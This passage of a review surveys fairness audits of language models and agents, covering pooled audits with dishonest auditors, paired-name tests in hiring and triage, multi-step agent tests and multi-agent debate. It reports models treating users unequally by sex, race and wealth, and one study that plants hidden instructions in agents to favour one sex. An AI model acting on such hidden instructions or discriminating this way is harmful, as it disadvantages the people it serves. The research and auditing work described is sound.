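This gives the same result that one auditor would get from all the queries. Averaging separate estimates works less well when the auditors see different kinds of people. In a simulation with 20 auditors and very uneven data, the middle 90% of the separate estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many had the wrong sign.

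The pooled figure can also show a gap that no individual auditor finds. Suppose one auditor submits 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and half of each group get a positive decision. Another submits 10 from A and 90 from B, and a tenth of each group get one. Neither auditor sees a gap, yet the combined rates are 46% for A and 14% for B. The 32-point gap correctly measures demographic parity across the pooled cases, but it comes entirely from differences between the two sets of cases. The auditors would have to compare similar cases from both groups to find out whether the system itself responds to group membership.

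Auditors can also falsify the counts they share, since nobody can check them against the original queries. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a clearly biased model look fair. Biswas and colleagues propose a defence called Auditopus, which collects the counts over many rounds and gives less weight to an auditor whose new figures don't fit its earlier ones. Because it doesn't compare auditors with one another, an honest hospital with unusual patients loses little influence.

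In tests on occupation predictions by Llama 3.1 8B, with 1 to 19 dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones, Auditopus reduced the average error by 78%, from 0.158 to 0.034. The dishonest auditors got the model wrongly declared fair in 97% of runs without a defence and in 3% with Auditopus. The failures all occurred where the model's true gap was only slightly above the permitted limit, so a small distortion was enough to change the verdict. The simulated dishonest auditors also worked independently and adjusted their figures in every round, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect.

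## What paired tests have found, and what a name stands for

Paired tests of language models have found bias in both directions. In an early audit, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match CVs to vacancies. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, report that those models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. In several later tests of chat models, white men's names scored lowest, as they did in AgentFairBench. In other tests, women or Black men still do worse, and some models favour women on some questions and men on others.

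### Results in hiring

Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral the CVs and interview transcripts of job applicants, changing only names and pronouns. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by a few percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the transcripts, or described the employer's district as mostly white instead of diverse. They also calculated impact ratios, but these were too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

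Some older models preferred women when hiring but offered them less money. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which began as a 2024 master's thesis, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 CVs to Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked in separate calls how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire, and what to pay. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, and they mostly got higher ratings too. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women lower pay. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

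*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a much larger test. The researchers wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) then estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82% ($756 to $2,715). Differences between racial groups depended much more on the model. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

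The top-five job suggestions for the male and female versions of a CV shared few titles. Keita and colleagues checked whether noise could explain this in a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini. They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The overlap was 0.527 between the male and female versions and 0.517 between two answers to the same prompt, so the low overlap in this experiment was not evidence of bias.

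### Results in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used the records of real patients at a Boston hospital. They took each patient's complaint, vital signs and medication and added an invented first name that suited the recorded sex and race. They then made a second version that changed only the sex and the name. Five models, run at temperature zero, rated the urgency of both versions for 9,346 patients on a five-level scale.

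| Model | Flip rate when sex and name change | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Flips against women per flip against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews removed the identifying details to see whether this would make the models fairer. Without a name, age or sex, the two versions of a patient are the same text, so any remaining disagreement has to be noise. The middle column therefore gives an estimate of the noise, but a rough one, because some cases may be harder to judge without the patient's age. By this estimate, the flip rates of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are no higher than noise would produce, although the paper treats all five models as clearly sensitive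 to gender.

DeepSeek is nevertheless the most biased of the five, judged by the direction of its flips rather than their number. When its answers differed, it gave the less urgent level to the woman in about 770 pairs and to the man in about 360. Chance would almost never produce that split. Among patients with chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

DeepSeek would also have passed a calibration audit. At each urgency level DeepSeek assigned, the hospital had admitted men and women at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Calibration doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have assigned a patient the same level if the patient's sex were different.

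### Why the directions conflict

The age of the models cannot be the whole explanation, because Gerszberg and colleagues found gaps in opposite directions in the same models. The type of output requested seems to matter more. In both studies that asked for a salary, men got higher figures, while ratings and hiring decisions mostly favoured women. Salary estimates may reproduce pay gaps in the training text, but neither study tested this. The pattern for race is less consistent. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones.

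Making a model choose between two people can also reveal a gap that is hard to see when it rates them one at a time. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for things such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When the outcome was unwelcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Rozado notes that an earlier experiment with CVs also found a preference for women in forced choices, and a much weaker one when models rated each CV alone.

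Part of that difference is arithmetic. If two equally good candidates receive scores with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model adds $\delta$ points for one group, that group's candidate comes out ahead with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 4 points, an advantage of a single point out of 100 gives a split of 57 to 43. An audit of individual ratings could easily miss that point. A forced choice also introduces a bias of its own, as Rozado's models chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time. This was as large as the effect of gender, so an auditor has to show each pair in both orders.

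The wording around the candidate can change the result as well. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose race the profile stated outright. Half of the job advertisements used inclusive language. The others, for the same job titles, used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite employers links to exclusion. The average scores out of 10 were:

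| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

The paper calls the larger drops in non-white candidates' averages a penalty. Yet white candidates have the lowest average in both columns, so the second kind of advertisement mostly took away an advantage that the first kind had given everyone else. Two auditors could report opposite findings from this table, depending on whether they compared groups or advertisements. The order reversed when the same models played job seekers and rated their own interest. With "cultural fit" wording, white personas scored 7.42 and Black personas 6.88.

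Gender followed a similar pattern. Women scored 6.72 and men 6.85 for jobs whose advertisements stressed competition and dominance, but women scored 7.53 and men 7.11 when the advertisements stressed cooperation. The researchers tested the change in each group's score between the two kinds of advertisement, and only the women's change was significant. They did not test whether women's and men's scores differed within either kind.

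Instructions to be fair don't have a predictable effect either. In the triage experiment, GPT-4.1-Nano made 1.11 flips against women for each one against men under the standard prompt, and 0.80 when instructed to ignore demographics. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. Context can matter too. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the prompt included realistic hiring details. Tambe's results, however, depended little on context.

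Several researchers suspect that training intended to stop models from disadvantaging women and minorities has made them favour these groups instead. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative and Gerszberg and colleagues both raise the possibility, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi call it "prosocial overcorrection". It would explain why the preference appears in ratings and hiring decisions, where a model might recognise a question about discrimination. It explains the salary gaps and DeepSeek's triage decisions less well. None of the experiments described here compares a model before and after that training, so overcorrection remains a plausible guess.

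### What a name carries

A name signals more than a person's race or sex. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names also signal education, income and citizenship. Many names suggest an age, because fashions change, and some suggest a religion. A rare name may also break into more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that the number of tokens alone can affect results.

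Using many names for each group averages out the quirks of particular names, but it does not remove associations that a group's names share. If the Black names on an auditor's list suggest poorer families than the white names do, the measured effect of race will include an effect of class.

An applicant called Lakisha loses the job whether the model marked her down for her race or for the income it associated with her name, so the distinction makes little practical difference to her. It matters a great deal to someone trying to fix the model, or to predict how it would treat a Black applicant called Emily. A paired test supports the claim that the model responds to these names. To claim that it responds to race, the auditor needs further evidence, such as results from names matched for class, or the same result from several different cues for race.

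Changing the name without changing the group is a useful check. Young and Matthews swapped names within the same sex and race, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. DeepSeek's decisions changed in 9.9% of cases, not far below the 12.0% when both name and sex changed, but the same-group flips had no direction. When the researchers kept the name and changed only the stated sex, 1.57 decisions flipped against women for each one that flipped against men. When they also changed the name to match, the ratio was 2.15, so the name seems to strengthen the effect of the stated sex.

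The same check on Gemini is harder to interpret because the researchers ran it through a different commercial service from the main test. Changing only the name, changing only the sex, and removing both each altered 18% to 19% of decisions, compared with 11.7% in the main test. The similar rates across three such different edits suggest that much of the change came from the switch of service.

Auditors can also test whether a model recognises the intended group. Keita and colleagues tested this with full profiles, which included affiliations and, for some groups, a second language. Four models correctly identified at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison between Black and white versions may therefore compare a candidate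 whose race is obvious to the model with one whose race is unclear to it.

### Pronouns, descriptions and dialect

Other gender cues can give different results from names. In Rozado's experiment, removing the explicit gender field and leaving only names reduced the share of choices that went to women from 56.4% to 54.1%. Gerszberg and colleagues compared gendered names with neutral names followed by pronouns, and found that the pay difference in Mistral and the smallest Llama model was about twice as large with pronouns. Pronouns carry less information about class or age than names do, but putting them after a name is unusual on many CVs and may reveal that gender is being tested.

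Keita and colleagues separated the name from the way a CV describes its owner. In their main test, male versions used words like "decisive" and female versions words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. For a follow-up with 300 CVs, they gave some male names the female wording and the reverse. The effect of the name line (name, title and pronouns) and the effect of the wording then add up to the full gap. For the ordinary recruiter, the male version's salary advantage broke down as follows:

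| Model | Name line | Wording | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the wording produced the whole gap. An auditor who changed only names would have found no significant bias, although women whose CVs describe them in the usual way would still get lower estimates. But some of the wording may be relevant to the job, since male versions could include a phrase like "business leader". Whether responding to such words counts as bias depends on whether an employer can learn anything true about the candidate from them.

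The way a person speaks can also be a cue. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), 18 models judged call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern. Averaged over all the changes tested, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. Swapping in a name from another ethnic group flipped 6.02% of verdicts on average, compared with 9.71% when the name was combined with cues such as a few words of Spanish.

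These results don't show that speech affects the models more than names do, because the second edit also changes more of the text, and edits that signal no group had effects of a similar size. Making the worker more or less formal flipped 7.07% of verdicts, and changing how much sympathy the worker expressed flipped 7.85%. A flip rate also doesn't show whether Hispanic workers gained or lost.

Evidence on dialect suggests that a test that varies only names could miss harmful racial bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A model trained to be careful with obvious signs of race might rate applicants with Black-sounding names generously and still mark down the way some Black applicants write.

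### From the test to a system in use

A paired test measures a model's response to particular cases, and the people who meet the system in practice may be different. If $w_c$ is the share of real cases of type $c$ and $\Delta_c$ is the gap the test found for that type, the overall gap to expect is

$$\Delta = \sum_c w_c \Delta_c$$

Gemini's triage results show how much the mix of ages can matter. Subtracting flips against men from flips against women gives about −0.6 per 100 pairs for patients aged 18 to 44, 2.6 for those aged 45 to 64, and 3.9 for those over 64. The expected net figure would be about 0.1 at a clinic where these groups make up 80, 10 and 10% of patients, and 3.2 at one where they make up 10, 20 and 70%. Young and Matthews chose their cases to cover every level of urgency, so patients in the most urgent group made up 16.8% of the sample, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's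 eligible visits. The averages in their paper therefore don't estimate what would happen in that hospital or any other.

Young and Matthews point out that their written test cases also omit what a triage nurse can see, such as whether a patient is pale or struggling to walk. Extra information might weaken the effect of a name by giving the model better evidence, or it might introduce new cues. An agent with a memory may also read earlier assessments of the same person, so a small bias in one assessment could affect later ones. In the call-centre study, telling the model about a worker's past performance had the largest effects, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts.

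The effect of a gap in ratings also depends on how the employer uses them. Suppose two groups' ratings follow normal curves of the same width, with one group's average a tenth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer interviews everyone above the higher group's median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If it raises the cut-off so that only the top 1% of the higher group passes, the ratio falls to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Human review may not correct the difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs alongside a simulated biased model and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

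A paired test can reveal more about past human decisions than about the model in use. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to imitate the triage decisions in French hospital records and then swapped the patients' sex. It found a consistent asymmetry and reproduced it with American records. The paper warns that this is "not yet an operational fairness audit" of triage practice, because someone would first have to check the result against blinded clinicians, patient charts or outcomes.

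Defenders of paired tests have a strong reply. The men and women in an employer's records differ in experience, in the jobs they apply for and in many ways that nobody recorded. Any of these differences could cause a gap in selection rates, and statistical adjustment can only account for the recorded ones. In a paired test, the two files are identical except for the cue, so a consistent difference in results beyond noise must come from the cue. Economists' field experiments use the same logic. Keita and colleagues cite one with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

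The reply is right about cause, but it does not show how large the effect is elsewhere. The economists' 2.1 points measure what real employers did, whereas most tests of language models measure what a model did with a prompt the researchers wrote. A deployer can make the test much more realistic by running it on its own system, using copies of past applications and its actual prompts, tools and cut-offs. Keita and colleagues likewise recommend testing the specific model, version and prompt on the employer's own applications. Even then, swapping the name on a real application leaves the applicant's school, postcode and writing style unchanged, and the model may respond to those too.

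## Tests of agents over several steps

Swapping the name on an application shows how an agent judges a file it has already opened. An auditor who tests only a recruiting agent's final decision could therefore find no bias even if the agent's searches had left out most of the female candidates.

### How small gaps add up

As in the earlier example with three stages, gaps that pass the four-fifths rule one at a time can fail it together, and over more stages even smaller gaps are enough. Suppose the agent searches for candidates, opens files, asks for missing documents, writes notes and draws up a shortlist, and women get through each of these five stages at 95% of the men's rate. For the whole process the ratio is

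$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

which fails.

Testing the whole process can also require fewer applicants than testing a single stage. If 80% of men and 76% of women pass each of five stages, the gap at one stage reaches the usual significance threshold with about 820 applicants of each sex. Over all five stages, 33% of men and 25% of women get through, and about 290 of each sex are enough.

A later step can also correct an earlier one. Suppose a first search finds 80% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, a ratio of 0.75. The agent then runs a broader search that finds half of the people the first one missed in each group. It has now found 90% of the men and 80% of the women, a ratio of 0.89. An auditor who looked only at the first search would have reported a problem that the agent went on to reduce.

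Multiplying the ratios gives the exact answer if each ratio describes the people who reached that stage. Auditors may instead test each stage separately on the same set of cases. Multiplying then assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that passing one stage doesn't change a woman's chance of passing the next. Suppose all the men pass, and each of five stages, tested alone, rejects five of the same 100 women. If every stage rejects the same five, 95 women get through and the true ratio is 0.95, but only 75 get through if each stage rejects a different five. When one language model carries out every stage, it may well reject the same people each time, and multiplying would then overstate the harm.

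### Where unequal treatment can enter

| Step | How treatment could differ | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The agent searches less thoroughly for one client than for another | Wording and number of searches |
| Retrieval | The database holds less material about one group, or ranks it lower | Whose files appear, and how high |
| Tool choice | The agent runs a background check on some candidates only | How often each tool runs |
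| Request for information | The agent asks some people for proof and takes others at their word | Request rates |
| Memory | The agent reuses an earlier guess about a person | Decisions with and without the stored note |
| Final decision | The same evidence leads to different results | Scores and decisions |

Retrieval can serve some groups worse than others even if the model is unbiased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a question asked in Santali, an Indian language, about a benefit scheme, which a system answers from an English circular or not at all. The proposed remedy is to check what the document collection covers, because a fairness constraint on the model wouldn't help.

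An agent's choice of tools can affect the companies that supply them. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested models on groups of interchangeable online services and found that they favoured some providers over others. Sellers can also influence what an agent chooses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how strongly a single sentence in a product listing attracts AI shoppers, using 113,472 trials with seven models. At equal prices, an agent may pick the promoted product nearly every time, so the selection rate doesn't show how strong the attraction is. The researchers therefore looked for the price premium that exactly offsets it. An auditor could use the same method to measure an agent's preference for one kind of seller in money.

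There is little evidence on bias in agents' requests for information. In the hiring test by Morla and colleagues, Haiku said it would ask for more information in 10 of 60 calls about Black women and 5 of 60 about white women. With samples this small, the difference could be noise (p = 0.78 across the six groups). But a real difference could matter a good deal. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. The best single predictor of a model's accuracy was the share of the available information it requested (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking more questions improves a diagnosis, but an agent that asked fewer questions about some patients might well serve them worse.

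An agent with memory can store a guess about a user and keep acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that infers "likely low income" a single time and applies it in every later interaction, although no official record contains it and the person cannot correct it. Two experiments suggest that stored facts do carry over into other tasks. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that truthful memories about a user made agents more likely to choose the wrong tool settings on unrelated tasks. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), models answered standard questions about other people's emotions more accurately when the stored user profile described someone privileged.

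### Replaying one step

To find out which step responds to a group cue, an auditor can replay a stored trace:

1. She picks one step and restores everything the model had in front of it at that point, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results.
2. She makes a second copy and changes the group cue only in the input to that step.
3. She runs the step several times with each copy and compares the actions.

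Morla and colleagues define the disparity at component $c$ as

$$\Delta_c = E\big[\delta(a_g, a_{g_0})\big]$$

where $a_g$ is the action with the cue for group $g$, $a_{g_0}$ is the action with the cue for a reference group, and $\delta$ is a measure of difference such as a flip. They did not calculate it for separate components. The original copy needs fresh runs too, because the action in the log is only one draw from a noisy model.

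*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of a single component. Four models summarised 1,073 synthetic CVs for real job advertisements, and only the applicant's name varied, across eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the person suited the job. The instructions also required neutral pronouns, and 99.6% of the 982,656 summaries left out the applicant's first name. The name could therefore influence anyone who later used those summaries only by changing their wording.

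The summaries differed only slightly in wording between groups, by less than one word in average length and no more than 0.01 in average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. To allow for noise, Nghiem and colleagues compared summaries for different names with repeated summaries for the same name. The factual content stayed largely stable, while the evaluative wording varied a little more with the name, mostly in a few extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these differences made its decisions less stable, but no group consistently did worse. An audit of selection rates could miss this instability, although some applicants would have got a different decision under another name.

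An auditor must also be able to run the component. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that hiring systems often combine parts from several vendors, which makes the source of a bias hard to isolate.

### When the log runs out

Replay works for one step at a time. Suppose the agent originally searched for "certified accountant", but searches for "bookkeeper" when the cue is changed. The log contains no results for "bookkeeper", and if the auditor supplies the results of the old search, she is testing a situation that could never have occurred.

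An auditor could keep only the runs in which the action stays the same, but those are the runs in which the cue made no difference. Few such runs may remain. If each action has a 10% chance of changing, from noise or from the cue, only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of runs still match the log after ten steps.

One solution is to build an environment that can respond to whatever the agent does. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for their clinical agent, which assesses the patient's urgency, orders tests, receives the results, reassesses, prescribes and writes up the case. The results come from a prepared file and depend only on the case and the tests ordered, so two versions of a patient who have the same tests get the same results. If the agent orders different tests for them, it continues with different information, and the researchers count this as one way for bias to spread from one step to the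 next.

The researchers also fixed the order of the stages, so that two versions of a patient go through the same stages whatever the cue. This makes any difference between the versions easier to trace, but the test can't detect an agent that would skip a stage for some patients. So far the researchers have used the system to measure noise and have published no estimate of bias from it.

An auditor can also rerun the whole agent on a copy of its real tools. This measures the total effect of the cue, including paths the log didn't record. It requires many more runs, because noise at an early step changes the later steps.

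### Agents that run their tools

Few published tests both vary a person's group and let an agent use its tools. The most extensive one concerns wealth. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes in computer science. In each trial, the agent could look up the user's profile or read their emails, and then chose five options from a fixed list of 200. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", but differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

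Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with reliable data. When given the full user profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps between wealthier and poorer users: $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. User information raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones.

The trials with emails show how the gap in flight prices depends on what the agent reads:

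| What the agent could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | near zero | near zero |
| Two emails of its choice | $248 | $175 |
| The whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| The structured profile | $198 | $177 |

The gap was sometimes larger when an agent read less, possibly because it read about money first. The tool-call logs show that when Gemini could open only two emails, it opened the two about money in 97% of trials. The logs also help to explain why two small models had small gaps. Qwen3.5-2B looked up financial information in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found it but didn't use it. An auditor who saw only the final recommendations could not have distinguished these cases.

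Wealthy travellers may prefer a more comfortable seat, which could justify recommending them more expensive flights, but not when they ask for the cheapest one. When users did ask for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, and its responses rarely mentioned using any factor besides price. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

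Priyanshu and colleagues also tried blocking one part of the profile at a time. Blocking the financial part cut the flight gaps to less than about $20. Blocking employment left most of the gap in place and raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Removing one sensitive field therefore doesn't protect users if other fields carry the same information.

The experiment used invented users and a single request per run. Its sharp contrast between rich and poor probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among ordinary users. It also did not vary race or sex. Where wealth differs between racial groups, the same behaviour would lead to different recommendations for those groups, but nobody has measured by how much.

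An agent can also expose its user to unequal treatment by someone else. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one agent shop for headphones from another in 720 conversations. In half of them, the buying agent had a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the most the user would pay. Its estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar the researchers intended the user to be willing to pay, and by $0.93 after they deleted every remark about the user's job, lifestyle or finances. When the agent had only a confidential budget in dollars, the estimate rose by $0.21. The way an agent shops can therefore reveal what its user can afford. The experiment measured what a seller could learn, but did not test whether sellers would charge some users more.

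Other tests of this kind lack one ingredient or another:

- *EconEvals* (2025) varied the user's name in a test of how patient six models are when making economic choices. It found no significant differences by race and one small difference by gender, in Gemini 3 Pro Preview. With 12 comparisons, at least one false alarm is almost as likely as not.
- *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested agents that talk to simulated patients. Average scores differed by at most 0.11 points between age groups and 0.14 between gender identities. A patient's personality mattered more, changing GPT-5.5's triage score by up to 0.79 points.
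- *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) sent four models 80,000 queries about negotiation in its main study, but the models only advised people and did not negotiate for them.
- *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) asks whether the same applications advance when one agent represents the employer and another the candidate, without comparing demographic groups.
- *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) deliberately leaves out customers' identities, so that its results reflect only skill at setting prices.

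### Bias in groups of agents

Some systems have several models discuss a case before deciding. The group can be more accurate for one sex than the other even if each model is equally accurate for both. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time for both men and women, and the majority decides. If the models make their mistakes about men independently, the majority is right about men 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes about women, the majority is right about women only 80% of the time. Testing the models one by one wouldn't reveal this gap, because it comes from how their errors overlap.

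Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, looked for such effects in 20 systems, each made of three different models. They drew on ten models in all. Twelve systems predicted whether 488 people in a standard US dataset earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether 763 German bank customers were high credit risks. The models debated for up to five rounds until they agreed. In the "memory" format they saw one another's answers from the start, while in "collective refinement" each first wrote a draft alone. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income systems:

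| Models | Each model alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all the systems, debate usually reduced bias slightly. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. In the worst 5% of comparisons, however, it grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data.

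Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members' biases. The majority vote example shows that such unpredictability is possible, but their figures are weaker evidence that it occurred. If the 488 people were half men and half women, the rise from 0.115 to 0.133 would amount to four or five more errors about one sex. The main results include no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of the changes may be noise. The largest percentage increases can also come from tiny starting gaps. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 is an increase of 900%. The researchers also told single models not to give reasons but told debating models to give them, so reasoning may have caused part of the change.

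Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a bias and followed its effects. Their agents predicted which students would pass a course, using Portuguese school records for 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. Some agents had hidden instructions to favour one sex in borderline cases. The researchers measured the effect as

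$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_{\bar f} - b_{\bar f})$$

where $b$ and $r$ are a group's predicted failure rates without and with the hidden instructions, $f$ is the favoured group and $\bar f$ the other one. If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% for women and rise from 30% to 35% for men, the favour bias strength (FBS) is 0.15.

The largest system had one agent that described patterns in the data, one that made predictions and one that acted as judge. It also had a conventional statistical model. When the statistical model and the predicting agent agreed, their shared answer stood, and when they disagreed, the judge decided. The table shows the results on the mathematics data for instructions that favoured women:

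| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The paper's abstract describes the combined effect as larger than the sum of the separate ones. In this system, that was clearly true only for Gemini-3. GPT-5.4's difference was within the margins of error, and for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

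The system's design may explain Gemini-3's result. If only the predicting agent is biased, its disagreements with the statistical model go to an unbiased judge. If all three are biased, more cases reach the judge, which also favours women. When only the predicting agent had the hidden instructions, the average effect was 74% smaller in this system than in one without the statistical model and judge. An independent check can therefore greatly reduce the effect of a bias, as long as the agent that settles disagreements doesn't share it. Because Wu and colleagues planted the bias, their experiment can't show how often it would arise without such instructions.

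### An atlas of everyday decisions

Most audits choose a domain such as hiring in advance. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched much more widely. They took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days, and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn. For each of the 804 pairings, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, then chose between them as each of 20 invented characters from every group. The researchers kept the 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

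Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. In 20 cases, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online portal, 39.9% of the time, while white, Black and Asian characters did so 57.4% of the time. In one case, a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. At least one group was unanimous in 48.6% of cases, even though its 20 characters had different backgrounds and personalities.

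The atlas can't show how common such differences are, because the researchers were looking for them. When a situation produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write a new situation up to three times, using the previous gap and p-value as feedback. With four attempts at the 5% level, a pairing with no real difference has about a 19% chance of producing a case, so if none of the 804 pairings had a real difference, about 150 would still produce one.

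The actual total is far higher, so most of the cases are probably not due to chance. Two other models repeated 306 cases and put the groups in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them. But the search rewarded situations that brought out a difference and discarded the rest, so 506 out of 804 shows how well the search worked, not how often agents stereotype people.

Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases and agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, though their combined choices separated some cases from others. They gave higher priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where a whole group made the same choice. They gave gender cases the lowest priority, and some accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. When female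 characters were more likely to set off an alarm at a stranger's visit, one participant objected that the model made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". Such votes can help identify neglected cases, but they are a poor way to decide which cases are harmless.

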